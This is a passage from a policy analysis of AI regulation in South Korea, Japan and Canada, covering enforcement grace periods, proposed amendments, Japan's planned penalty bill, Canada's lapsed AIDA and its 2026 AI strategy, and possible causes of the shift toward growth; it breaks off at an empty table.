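Min argues that the Act is "largely an empty shell", and quotes the ministry as wanting an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Lee & Ko's lawyers translate the same aim much more mildly, as an effect "substantially equivalent to a regulatory grace period". Either way, the ministry intended the law to put little pressure on companies at first.

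The grace period is a moratorium on enforcement for ordinary breaches. A company that fails to label its images during this period has almost no reason to expect a penalty from the ministry. But the duties still apply, whereas a true moratorium would suspend them too, as the EU did for high-risk systems. Unlike the EU's delay, South Korea's grace period exempts no product permanently, so a chatbot launched in mid-2026 will need the right notices when fines begin.

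The Act also seems to be influencing some companies already. The questions to the help desk came from businesses asking how to comply, and the US government advises American exporters to assess their products before they enter the Korean market. Neither fact shows how many companies comply. The closest European parallel is the first year of the duties for general-purpose models, which also passed without fines, but the Commission then gained much stronger powers than South Korea's ministry will have.

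### Amendments in both directions

Members of the National Assembly proposed nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. The table shows seven that Ahn Se-jun (2026) describes in detail in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*.

| Proposal | Sponsor's party | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety | People Power Party | Stricter |
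| Make companies limit what AI agents may do and manage the risks of connecting them to other systems | Democratic Party | Stricter |
| Require security reviews before public bodies use AI | Democratic Party | Stricter |
| Treat AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact | Progressive Party | Stricter |
| Drop labels for simple editing, such as colour correction | Democratic Party | Lighter |
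| Confirm that developers may train AI on data that is not personal | Democratic Party | Lighter |
| Have developers add machine-readable marks and service companies add visible ones | People Power Party | Clearer |

Lee's Democratic Party proposed both stricter and lighter rules, so the disagreement is not simply between government and opposition. Parliament could also combine the two approaches, for example by exempting colour-corrected photographs from labelling while requiring controls on AI agents, which the current Act does not specifically address.

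The ministry is preparing changes of its own. In March 2026 it set up a study group of 50 people from academia, industry and civil society. A smaller group began turning their ideas into legal text in September, according to Lee Na-yeon's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). Where members disagree sharply, the drafters may write alternative versions of a clause. The ministry planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of the year.

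On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee adopted principles for all future AI legislation. Lawmakers had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the four years of the previous parliament (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*). The committee wants ministries to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before they write new ones. The main exception is defence and national security, which the Act does not cover. The committee also left room for a separate law on AI data centres.

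For companies, the committee prefers clarifying existing duties to adding new ones. But it wants rapid legislation if misuse of AI creates a real danger to people's lives, safety or basic rights that existing laws cannot deal with. That condition could hold back rules until a danger has materialised, although rules on the most capable models would be most useful before then. The principles guide ministries, however, and parliament can still pass stricter bills. The committee also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the action plan.

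### Fines after January 2027

The ministry promised a grace period of "at least" one year, so fines could begin on 22 January 2027. By early December it had not announced whether they would. On 8 December the Korea Enterprises Federation, the main employers' group, asked the government for an extension. It argued that the transparency standards were unclear and that the ministry had not finalised its detailed rules on high-impact AI, according to Kim Si-so (2026), in *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"*. One developer feared having to rebuild systems if the provisional standards changed.

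European companies made a similar argument about missing standards, but in South Korea the ministry is responsible for the unfinished rules and can end the uncertainty by completing them. Until it does, an extension for high-impact AI would be reasonable. The case for extending simple duties, such as telling users they are dealing with AI, is weaker. Companies also risk less than their European competitors, because for most duties they would receive an order to correct the problem before any fine.

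The ministry set the grace period itself, so it can probably extend it without a vote in parliament. Stimson's analysis recommends against another general extension and suggests instead phasing in enforcement, as the EU originally planned, and raising the fines.

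## A law to promote AI: Japan

Japan had no binding AI rules to loosen, so it hardly turned from safety to growth. In 2024 its government considered binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, but chose a law to promote AI instead. Parliament passed that law, which contains no fines, in May 2025. The larger change was towards safety and came in 2026, when the government, as AI-enabled cyberattacks increased, outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI to take safety measures and penalize those that defy the government.

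### The debate of 2024

The evidence that Japan changed course comes mainly from early 2024, when, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the government signalled a preference for strong regulation. That February, four lawyers and a professor from a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) wrote *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), an outline of binding rules for frontier developers. They argued that the EU, the United States and China were moving towards legal regulation of frontier models, though they noted that the American executive order of 2023 bound only federal agencies. In May, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), by a government team, discussed when binding law should apply, with a separate section on developers of high-risk AI.

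But Japan had long preferred guidelines. As president of the G7 in 2023, it led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Each country could decide how to make companies follow them, as the February outline pointed out, so a binding law would have been compatible with the process.

The LDP's official position was milder than the outline. Its white paper of April 2024, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (Liberal Democratic Party, 2024), introduced the aim of making Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country". According to the party's summary, it wanted to rely mainly on voluntary action, backed by guidelines and the "minimum necessary" binding law. The white paper treated safety and competitiveness as aims that support each other.

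The government settled on a similar approach that December. Its advisers wanted to limit legal regulation to problems that companies could not be expected to solve voluntarily, according to *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (Jiji Press, 2024). They also wanted a law that let officials ask Japanese and foreign companies for information. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told ministers to prepare a bill quickly.

Japan therefore gave up a proposal rather than a rule, and did so before the Paris summit. The growth slogan was older still.

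### What the AI Promotion Act requires

The upper house passed the law on 28 May 2025, as The Japan News reported in *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). The law is usually called the AI Promotion Act in English.

The Act takes the form of what Japanese lawyers call a fundamental law, or basic act. Such a law sets aims for a policy area, assigns responsibilities and often requires the government to write a plan, but generally leaves detailed duties to other laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act goes further, despite its similar name.

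Most of the 28 articles in the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (official translation, Japanese Law Translation, 2025) concern the government itself. The act creates a headquarters chaired by the prime minister, with every other minister as a member. The government must write a basic plan for AI and issue guidelines that reflect international norms.

Under Article 7, companies that develop, provide or use AI in their business should try to become more efficient and create new industries by using AI actively, and they must cooperate with the government's measures. The Act sets no penalty for companies that refuse.

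Article 16 contains the state's main powers over companies. Officials are to collect information on AI, analyse cases where its misuse has infringed people's rights, and give guidance and advice based on what they find. They may also take "other necessary measures". They might argue that this includes publishing the name of a company that ignores their advice, though the Act does not expressly allow it.

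The Act mentions crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible harms. It does not mention loss of control or weapons, the severe risks that Japan had recognised at the Seoul summit a year earlier.

### When an AI service causes harm

Suppose that a foreign company offers an image generator in Japan, and pupils use it to turn photographs of their classmates into sexual deepfakes. Officials could respond under the Act in four steps:

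1. They study the case under Article 16, which the government already planned to use for research on deepfakes.
2. They ask the company how its safeguards work, and it has a legal duty to cooperate.
3. They advise it to block such requests, and give schools and parents information about the risk.
4. If it does nothing, they repeat the advice or perhaps criticise the company in public.

The Act gives officials no power to fine a company, order it to change a product or suspend a service. Police and victims would have to rely on other laws, and may find it easier to pursue a pupil who made an image than a developer abroad. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that, according to the parliamentary debate, the Act should apply to foreign companies too. But this matters little if a company can ignore officials without legal consequences.

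### Low use and low investment

Japan's Cabinet Office gave two reasons for the law in an English overview: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many citizens were worried about it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* says the drafters deliberately avoided strict rules and penalties that could discourage investment and experiments.

Japan was behind in investment. Use of generative AI was also still low in some sectors in October 2026, when officials presented figures showing that 8.9% of organisations or workers in health, care and welfare used it, and 12.4% in logistics and transport (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示*, 2026).

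AI rules cannot be the main cause of Japan's lag in AI use and private investment, because Japan had hardly any such rules. The government named poor understanding of AI's benefits and risks as one obstacle. It also found that Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in both by 2025, but the Act was too new for these figures to show that it had failed.

### The first AI Basic Plan

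On 23 December 2025, the cabinet adopted the first plan under the Act, the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2025). Its four policies were to use AI, build it, make it trustworthy and prepare society for it. The government wanted to lead by example, and by July 2026 it was introducing generative AI to 180,000 public employees.

The plan's clearest proposal to loosen a rule was on privacy. Ministers wanted to amend the data protection law and revisit when developers need people's consent, to make it easier to develop AI with personal data. *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (Asia News Network, 2025) describes this as part of an effort to balance innovation with risk. The change could weaken people's control over their data, but it would not affect how developers test advanced models.

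Ministers also promised more resources for safety, even as the government promoted AI harder than before. They planned to double the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute immediately, and their benchmark was Britain's institute, which had about 200 people and an initial budget of about £100 million. If the Japanese institute had 20 to 30 staff, as the more established institutes did in 2024, doubling would give it 40 to 60, less than a third of the British number.

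### A second plan within seven months

The government normally revises the plan once a year but replaced this one in July 2026. It released a draft in June with the growing risk of cyberattacks in mind, including from models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026) says that AI agents have made the risks considerably more complex and serious. Its examples are chains of malfunctions that cause large failures, confusion over who is responsible, and autonomous cyberattacks.

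The government gave the safety institute a larger role, in which it would evaluate frontier models for threats to national security and collect information from abroad about incidents and vulnerabilities. The government also wanted to recruit more technical specialists and ensure that ministries used the institute's results when they revised their rules. Other officials would use frontier models to search for weaknesses in important government systems.

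Ministers kept the aim of making Japan the most AI-friendly country. But just over a year after parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, they also promised to review it.

### A bill with penalties

A government working group began that review on 28 October 2026 and had an outline three weeks later. On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill to strengthen the state's powers and introduce penalties, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government intends to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament.

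The table compares the Act with the working group's outline of 18 November, as described in Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026).

| | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Outline, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with duties | All that develop, provide or use AI in their business | Providers of high-performance AI with a certain level of use in Japan |
| Main risks | Crime, data leaks, copyright infringement | Cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, unexpected AI behaviour |
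| Safety measures | No specific duty | Required |
| Information | General duty to cooperate | Duty to report serious harm and answer official requests |
| State powers | Guidance and advice | Recommendations and orders as well |
| Penalties | None | For breaking reporting duties or orders |

The working group called these penalties "indirect". A company with poor safety measures would face one only if officials told it what to do and it refused. South Korea's law works similarly for most duties. This approach gives companies a chance to correct mistakes but does little to deter a first serious failure.

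The group did not want to regulate AI development or use as such, and saw no need to change the policy of promoting AI. It wanted binding rules only for new or unusually large dangers that existing laws could not deal with. The new rules would therefore probably not cover the image generator in the earlier example, even if it caused great distress.

Loss of control was one reason for the bill, according to a Kyodo report that the Chinese site Sina summarised in November 2026. The working group also cited the laws of California and the EU as precedents. So Japan is moving towards rules on frontier models partly because others already have them, much as the February 2024 outline proposed.

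The working group left open how capable a model must be for the duties to apply and how large the penalties would be. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year and on-site inspections. Jiji's report on the same draft gives no amounts, so these figures are uncertain.

### What companies told the working group

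The group heard from six companies on 11 November, and the published submissions show how far they disagreed.

Anthropic's Japanese branch said voluntary efforts were not enough. It supported clear rules and government oversight for frontier developers only, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted other countries to accept the same evaluation and report, so developers would not have to repeat them for each government.

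Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed any duties on companies before they release a model. It wanted incident reporting limited to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. That would leave out near misses, which could give officials a warning before anyone is hurt.

SB Intuitions, an AI developer owned by SoftBank, was concerned about trade secrets and paperwork. But it argued that if the rules did not apply to foreign services, Japanese companies would bear an unfair share of the burden. A domestic company can therefore have a competitive reason to want stronger enforcement, provided it also applies to foreign rivals.

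### Whether official advice is enough

Japan's reliance on voluntary rules has a reasonable basis. Ministries have long used "administrative guidance", which consists of non-binding requests to companies. Many companies comply anyway because they deal with the same officials for years, may need licences or public contracts, and would be embarrassed by public criticism. Officials can also revise guidelines much faster than parliament can amend a law, which is useful when the technology changes within months.

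This depends on how much a company values official approval. A Japanese bank that uses AI has good reason to keep its regulator happy. A foreign developer that earns most of its revenue elsewhere and has only a small office in Tokyo may have much less to lose. But a foreign company that hopes to sell to Japanese ministries may be as cooperative as any domestic firm.

The best available evidence is a short passage in the working group's outline, where the group reported that some companies did not cooperate with government inquiries under Article 16. A duty to cooperate, without a penalty, was therefore not enough to get information from everyone. The group did not name the companies or say how many others had complied, so the passage does not show that foreign companies were the problem or that guidance usually fails.

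The bill would only partly fix this. If Faisal's figure is right, the maximum fine would be about thirty times South Korea's but lower than the $1 million that California can impose. Large American developers could easily afford it, so their cooperation would still depend mostly on how much they value the Japanese market and good relations with Japan's government, unless the threat of prison for individuals sways them more.

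## A bill that lapsed: Canada

Canada's first AI bill lapsed because the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, a month before the Paris summit. The government's later decisions are better evidence of a turn from safety to growth. Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025, and his government planned to revive the bill's privacy rules but not its AI rules. In June 2026 it published an AI strategy with more than C$2.3 billion in new spending and no AI-specific law. But it also gave Canada's AI safety institute more money, and in September 2026 it began to campaign for an international body that would test AI models before release.

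### Defeated, lapsed or abandoned

A bill lapses when the session ends before the final vote, whatever lawmakers think of it. A lapse alone is weak evidence of a change in priorities, because it can result from an unrelated political crisis. It differs from a defeat, in which a majority votes against the bill, and from abandonment, in which the government could reintroduce a lapsed bill but decides not to.

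The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of Bill C-27, lapsed without the House of Commons ever voting it down. Members supported the bill in both second-reading votes in April 2023, by 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). A committee held 34 meetings on it over the next year and a half, the last on 26 September 2024, but did not finish its work.

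On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the prorogation of Parliament ended the session. The bill "died on the order paper", as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) put it. Vance gave his Paris speech five weeks later, so the speech cannot have caused the bill to lapse.

### What AIDA would have required

AIDA would have applied to companies that designed, developed, offered or managed AI systems in international or interprovincial trade. Each would have had to assess whether its system was "high-impact". According to a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2022), a company with a high-impact system would then have had to:

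- write a plan to reduce the risks;
- monitor whether the plan worked;
- publish a plain-language description of the system and its safeguards;
- notify the industry minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

The minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit and made a company fix the problems the audit revealed. If a system created a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could have ordered the company to stop using it.

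A company that broke these rules would have faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue. For the most serious offences, such as recklessly releasing a system that was likely to cause serious injury and did, the maximum would have been C$25 million or 5%. Individuals who committed those offences could have gone to prison for almost five years. A company with revenue of C$10 billion could have been fined C$500 million, whereas South Korea's highest fine is about $20,000.

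### Why the bill stalled

AIDA's biggest weakness was that ministers left its most important terms, including "high-impact" and "material harm", to be defined in later regulations. A company that sold software for ranking job applicants could have read the whole bill when it was introduced in 2022 without learning whether the stricter duties would apply to it.

The government tried to reassure people with an explanatory document, but the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman argued in his blog post *AIDA Companion Document* that it did not address the fundamental criticisms (Sookman, 2023). Critics also complained that ministers had consulted too few people before introducing the bill. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, proposed 19 amendments and suggested that the government consider withdrawing C-27.

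Other lawyers objected that AIDA exempted the government's own use of AI, which can be more dangerous than a bank's or a grocery store's. They also warned that the courts might find the bill beyond the federal government's powers, according to Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*.

Combining AI and privacy in one bill made it harder to pass. Business groups, scholars and privacy advocates all found fault with the privacy half, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A dispute about the right to be forgotten could therefore delay the rules on AI.

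Critics disagreed about whether the bill was too weak or too burdensome, so its slow progress does not show that Parliament had turned against regulation. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) note in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* that much of AIDA was explicitly tied to economic development, so it was not purely a safety measure.

### The half that ministers wanted back

Carney's Liberals, who had introduced AIDA, stayed in power after the April 2025 election. They could have reintroduced the bill or written a better one.

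In December 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said he would bring back the privacy part of C-27 but not its wide-ranging AI rules, according to The Canadian Press's *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (2025). Both parts had lapsed on the same day and for the same reason, so the lapse cannot explain why he wanted to revive only one. The AI part had serious flaws, but critics had also found many problems with the privacy part.

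Solomon had planned to introduce the privacy bill early in 2026, but in June the government was still promising it.

### Solomon's case against going alone

Solomon had said in June 2025 that he did not want to "over-index" on regulation and that Canada would not pursue comprehensive AI rules by itself, according to *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025). He called going alone a "waste of time" if the United States and China were not interested. He wanted rules that were "light, tight, and right", a slogan that does not specify what they would require.

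When Solomon took office, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said Canada could lose companies and capital to the United States if it followed Europe, but could face real harms without an effective response if it followed the United States (Geist, in *Solomon’s Choice*).

Solomon's argument is strongest for frontier models, because developers train most of them outside Canada and could withhold them from a small market. It is much weaker for rules on how businesses use AI. If a Toronto employer had to tell job applicants about its software, it could not easily move abroad to avoid the rule. The EU's law was already in force and South Korea had passed one, so Canada would not have been alone in regulating AI.

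In the same month, Canada dropped its digital services tax under American pressure and hosted the G7 summit in Kananaskis, Alberta. The G7 Research Group counted 47 commitments in the leaders' statement on "AI for Prosperity", and only eight of those commitments recognised any risks. The group considers this a deliberate shift from the emphasis on risks at Canada's previous G7 summit, in Charlevoix.

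### The "AI for All" strategy

The government held a national consultation in 2025, which drew more than 11,000 submissions, and appointed a 28-member task force to advise on a new strategy. Critics accused the task force of giving too much weight to industry. Ministers had aimed to finish the strategy, "AI for All", by the end of 2025 but did not publish it until 4 June 2026.

Its main targets concern growth. The government wants to raise the share of businesses using AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034, and hopes for 250,000 new jobs and almost C$200 billion in extra output, according to *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

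The table shows the largest new programmes and the funding for safety. The amounts come from *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by the federal industry department (ISED).

| Programme | C$ million |
|---|---|
| Subsidised computing power for smaller companies | 700 |
| Regional programmes for AI adoption and commercialisation | 500 |
| Growth fund for AI companies | 500 |
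| AI projects to improve health | 200 |
| Health data platforms | 200 |
| Commercialisation at the national AI institutes | 130 |
| Support for artists and other creators using AI | 50 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 |

The safety institute receives about 2% of this money, the same amount as the programme for creators. That share may understate the importance of safety, because testing models costs far less than providing computing power to thousands of companies. But most of the strategy's new money goes to growth.

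The government's own figures offer little evidence that regulation caused low adoption. About 8% of small and medium-sized Canadian businesses had adopted AI, compared with 18% in France and 26% in Germany, where parts of the EU AI Act already applied. Among Canadian companies that did not use AI, 78% saw no benefit for their goods or services. The government called this a "translation problem" and offered practical help, a response that fits the evidence better than loosening the rules would.

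### Privacy law in place of an AI law

Ministers wrote in the strategy that trustworthy AI needs "a safety-first approach grounded in law". The laws they had in mind were about privacy and online safety. They promised a fundamental right to privacy, protection against "surveillance pricing" (companies using personal data to set prices), and an online safety law that would cover chatbots as well as social media. A separate bill, which the government had introduced in December 2025, would ban distributing sexual deepfakes without consent.

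These measures would deal with some harms that worry many people. They would not replace most of AIDA.

| Subject | AIDA, 2022 | AI for All, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing risks | Duty for companies with high-impact systems | Voluntary certification |
| Transparency | Public description of each high-impact system | Promise of further work, including on watermarks |
| Serious harm | Duty to notify the minister | No general duty |
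| Dangerous systems | Minister could order a company to stop | No general power |
| Checks on AI systems | Audits on the minister's order | More money for the safety institute |
| Personal data | Separate part of the same bill | New privacy law |

Suppose a lender's software wrongly rejects people from a particular neighbourhood. A better privacy law might limit the data the lender can use. AIDA would also have required someone responsible for the software to look for the problem and reduce it, if the software counted as high-impact.

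Canada does have binding rules for AI in the federal government. Departments must assess the impact of automated decisions, tell the people affected and give reasons, according to Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*. The article recommends Canada's approach to other countries but finds that Canada has no clear oversight authority or specific enforcement mechanism for private companies. Canada's rules are therefore almost the reverse of AIDA, which would have bound companies but exempted the government.

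### Geist's complaint about transparency

In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, Geist accepts the decision to drop an EU-style law. He argues that the European model has not spread worldwide and that the EU has struggled to put it into practice. But he criticizes ministers for spending freely while postponing the hard choices, especially on transparency.

Geist wants a law that would make companies disclose where they use AI and which works they trained it on. It would also require disclosure when the police or other authorities demand users' data. He thinks privacy and online safety laws are necessary but would not cover automated hiring or police use of AI. He also doubts the government's commitment to privacy, because on the day it published the strategy it was pushing a bill that would make companies retain data about people's communications.

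A transparency law would be an easy first step and would help people who do not know that software made a decision about them. But disclosure alone does not give a rejected applicant the right to challenge the result, so such a law would cover only part of what AIDA attempted.

Helen Hayes of Simon Fraser University made a related criticism of the plan to build trust through free AI training: "Literacy is not a substitute for safety" (CFA, *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*, 2026). People can learn to use a system well without being able to tell whether its developer tested it properly.

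### The case for coordinating existing rules

*Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, by Stevenson and da Mota, makes a better argument against reviving AIDA than Solomon's. Canada's market is too small to make foreign companies adopt its standards, so a separate Canadian rulebook would mainly burden domestic companies that already have to satisfy regulators abroad. More than 98% of Canadian technology firms are small or very small, and 85% have fewer than ten employees.

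The researchers want Canada to help countries recognise each other's checks. If a Canadian company has tested its medical software for European regulators, for example, South Korea could accept the same results. Governments could also agree on common documents and let companies test a product against several countries' rules at once. The researchers would keep Canadian rules where the country has particular needs, such as in banking, Indigenous data and the French language.

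This could save exporters much work without lowering safety standards. But it does little about products sold only in Canada, which no foreign regulator would have checked. The paper also describes the EU AI Act as "fully in force", although its duties for high-risk systems will not start until December 2027 at the earliest.

Canada could combine the two ideas by passing a short law that requires companies to manage serious risks and accepts compliance with an equivalent foreign law as proof that they do. Companies that already meet strict rules abroad would have little extra to do, and the law would protect Canadians from companies that do not.

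### The safety institute and the alarm of 2026

Canada kept its AI Safety Institute. The strategy's C$50 million is meant to help it track new risks, do technical research and publish evaluations of models. If all of this money comes on top of the C$50 million planned in 2024, the government has doubled its commitment.

Public opinion gave ministers a reason to keep safety a priority. According to the strategy, half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity, and 36% think it is harmful to society, slightly more than the 34% who think it is good for society. These answers show worry rather than support for a particular law, but they make it hard to argue that the public wanted ministers to care less about safety.

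In June 2026 an American export ban forced Anthropic to suspend its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Carney compared the danger of relying on a few powerful models to the links between banks before the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. He was concerned about dependence on a few suppliers, which is a different problem from an AI system causing harm.

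Safety became more prominent in September, after a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic accused both of gambling with people's lives. Solomon called the growing appetite for AI regulation a "good thing", but avoided directly answering whether AI posed an existential risk (The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026)).

On the same day, he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. That is up to six times the new money for the safety institute, although Germany will share the cost. The investment is a substantial commitment to safety research, but it also backs a Canadian developer. The strategy had already presented LawZero, alongside the AI company Cohere, as a national asset.

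In October Carney appointed Bengio, along with other researchers and investors, to a new AI advisory council. Its subjects include competitiveness and AI adoption, according to *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council* (Hemmadi, 2026).

### A Technology Stability Board

Canada's most ambitious safety proposal is an international "technology stability board". Solomon discussed it with other G7 governments on 22 September 2026 and said it would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

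The idea grew partly out of talks with AI companies in June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed a forum where countries could set standards together, according to a colleague quoted by The Logic, a Canadian business news site. Carney, a former governor of the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which governments created after the 2008 crisis to coordinate financial rules. The board monitors risks and recommends standards, but national authorities have to put those standards into law and enforce them.

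A bank that ignores an agreed standard can face a national regulator with legal powers, but Canada has no such regulator for frontier AI. Under Canada's plan, the board might therefore find a dangerous flaw in a model that nobody in Canada could keep off the market. AIDA's power to stop a dangerous system might have helped, depending on how the government defined "high-impact".

The board would also need American cooperation, because most leading developers are in the United States. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly wanted Washington to lead any such effort. But the US was rejecting any push to regulate AI when Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight at the UN in September, according to The Canadian Press's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Without American support, the board would probably depend on companies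 to volunteer their models, as Britain's institute does.

Solomon's proposal is consistent with his position in 2025, when he objected to acting alone rather than to all regulation. But Canada had become bolder. In December 2025 Paul Samson, who heads the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, called the country "a little bit shy" about leading on international AI rules because of Trump and the large American technology companies. On 3 December 2026 Solomon told reporters that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

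## Why the change came when it did

No single cause explains why five governments gave growth more weight at about the same time. All five were worried about weak growth, but they had been for years. Late technical standards best explain which duties the EU postponed, and President Trump's return to office probably explains why Britain held back its AI bill. Company lobbying influenced the details of the EU's changes more clearly than the decision to make them.

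A useful explanation predicts both when a government would loosen its rules and which rules it would choose.

| Explanation | When rules would loosen | What would loosen | Fit with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak growth, new governments | In bad years or after elections | Anything that costs businesses money | Good on content, weak on timing |
| US pressure | After January 2025 | Rules that bind American companies | Fair for Britain, partial for the EU |
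| DeepSeek's R1 model | After January 2025 | Duties on model developers | Poor |
| Independence from the US | After signs that the US might cut off access | Rules that bind domestic developers | Good for spending, poor for rules |
| Company lobbying | After lobbying grew | Rules that cost the biggest lobbyists most | Partial |
| Missing standards | Shortly before a deadline | Only duties that depend on standards | Good for the EU's delay |
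| Fading alarm | By 2025, with a reversal after incidents | Work on severe risks | Poor for the loosening, good for the reversal |

### Weak growth and new governments

European productivity had been falling behind America's since the 1990s, but such a slow trend cannot by itself explain why governments acted in 2025. Draghi's report turned worry about it into a list of demands in September 2024, which helps explain the EU's timing but not the other countries'.

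A change of government explains the timing only in Canada, where Carney's ministers planned to revive the privacy half of Trudeau's bill but not the AI half. In Britain, Labour took power and within weeks promised an AI bill. South Korea's ministry was already considering softer investigations before President Lee took office.

Weak growth explains why the change reached far beyond AI, into areas such as climate policy, which an explanation based only on AI cannot do. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access* counts 421 climate-related meetings at the European Commission that mentioned simplification or competitiveness. Only 21 mentioned the Green Deal, the EU's main climate programme.

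### Two events on 20 January 2025

Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models at a much lower reported cost, and anyone could download it. The effects of the two events cannot be separated by timing alone, but neither could have caused changes made before that day.

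By the time Trump took office in January 2025, France had renamed its AI summit, Japan's advisers had favoured existing laws and voluntary effort, South Korea had passed an AI law with low fines, and Canada's AI bill had lapsed. Officials could have anticipated Trump's policies after his election in November 2024, but the summit's new title and Draghi's report on EU competitiveness came before the election.

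The EU did not delay the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American developers. If American pressure had driven the EU's decisions, American companies should have gained first. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that American advocacy explains some of the EU's priorities in applying the Act, and that may be true of the code of practice, which came late.

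The case that Washington influenced the change is stronger for Britain. Labour wanted both growth and an AI bill in July 2024, so its wish for growth cannot explain why it was holding the bill back by February 2025. The US administration had changed in between, and the Guardian reported that British ministers wanted to stay aligned with the new one.

After DeepSeek released R1, it seemed that those behind in AI could catch up without the largest budgets. Governments that drew this lesson would have had reason to fund their own models and relax the duties on developers. South Korea supported its own models by giving four teams computing power and data. But the EU kept the duties that would matter most to a European company like DeepSeek, and Britain had published its growth plan a week before R1 came out.

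R1 also gave governments a reason for caution. Italy and South Korea restricted DeepSeek's app within weeks because of privacy concerns. Kyle's instruction that Britain's institute should test models from any country is consistent with this caution. R1 probably made promises to catch up more convincing, but there is little sign that it changed any ally's AI rules.

### Independence from American AI

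People who want Europe to depend less on American technology disagree about what that goal means for regulation. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some industry executives have argued in open letters that AI rules could undermine Europe's technological sovereignty and drive companies abroad. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue instead that weaker digital rules strengthen Google, Microsoft and Meta.

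The wish for independence fits what governments spent money on, such as European computing centres, Korean models and Canada's support for LawZero, but not their changes to the rules. The EU's delay to its rules applies to American companies as much as to European ones. Governments had also done most of the loosening before June 2026, when an American export ban made Anthropic suspend two models and gave the clearest demonstration of dependence.

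### Who lobbied in Brussels, and what changed

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl analysed the lobbying budgets that organisations declare in the EU's transparency register. They found that the technology industry spent about €151 million a year, over 50% more than four years earlier (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*). Meta spent the most, €10 million. The number of full-time technology lobbyists rose from 699 in 2023 to 890, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

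In the first half of 2025, technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament, or about three every working day. AI was the most common subject, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

These figures measure access rather than influence, and the EU had already passed the original AI Act despite heavy lobbying. PYMNTS reported that Corporate Europe Observatory had counted at least 565 meetings about that law between members of the European Parliament and business interests. Other industries also had unusually good access in 2025. LobbyControl (2026) cites a Table.Media finding that companies met commissioners' staff more often that year than in any other since 2014.

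A better test is whether officials adopted what companies asked for. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's November 2025 proposals with lobbyists' position papers, article by article. The table shows three of the lobbyists' requests and adds what happened to each in the final law. DigitalEurope and Dot Europe are lobby groups whose members include large American technology companies.

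| Request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
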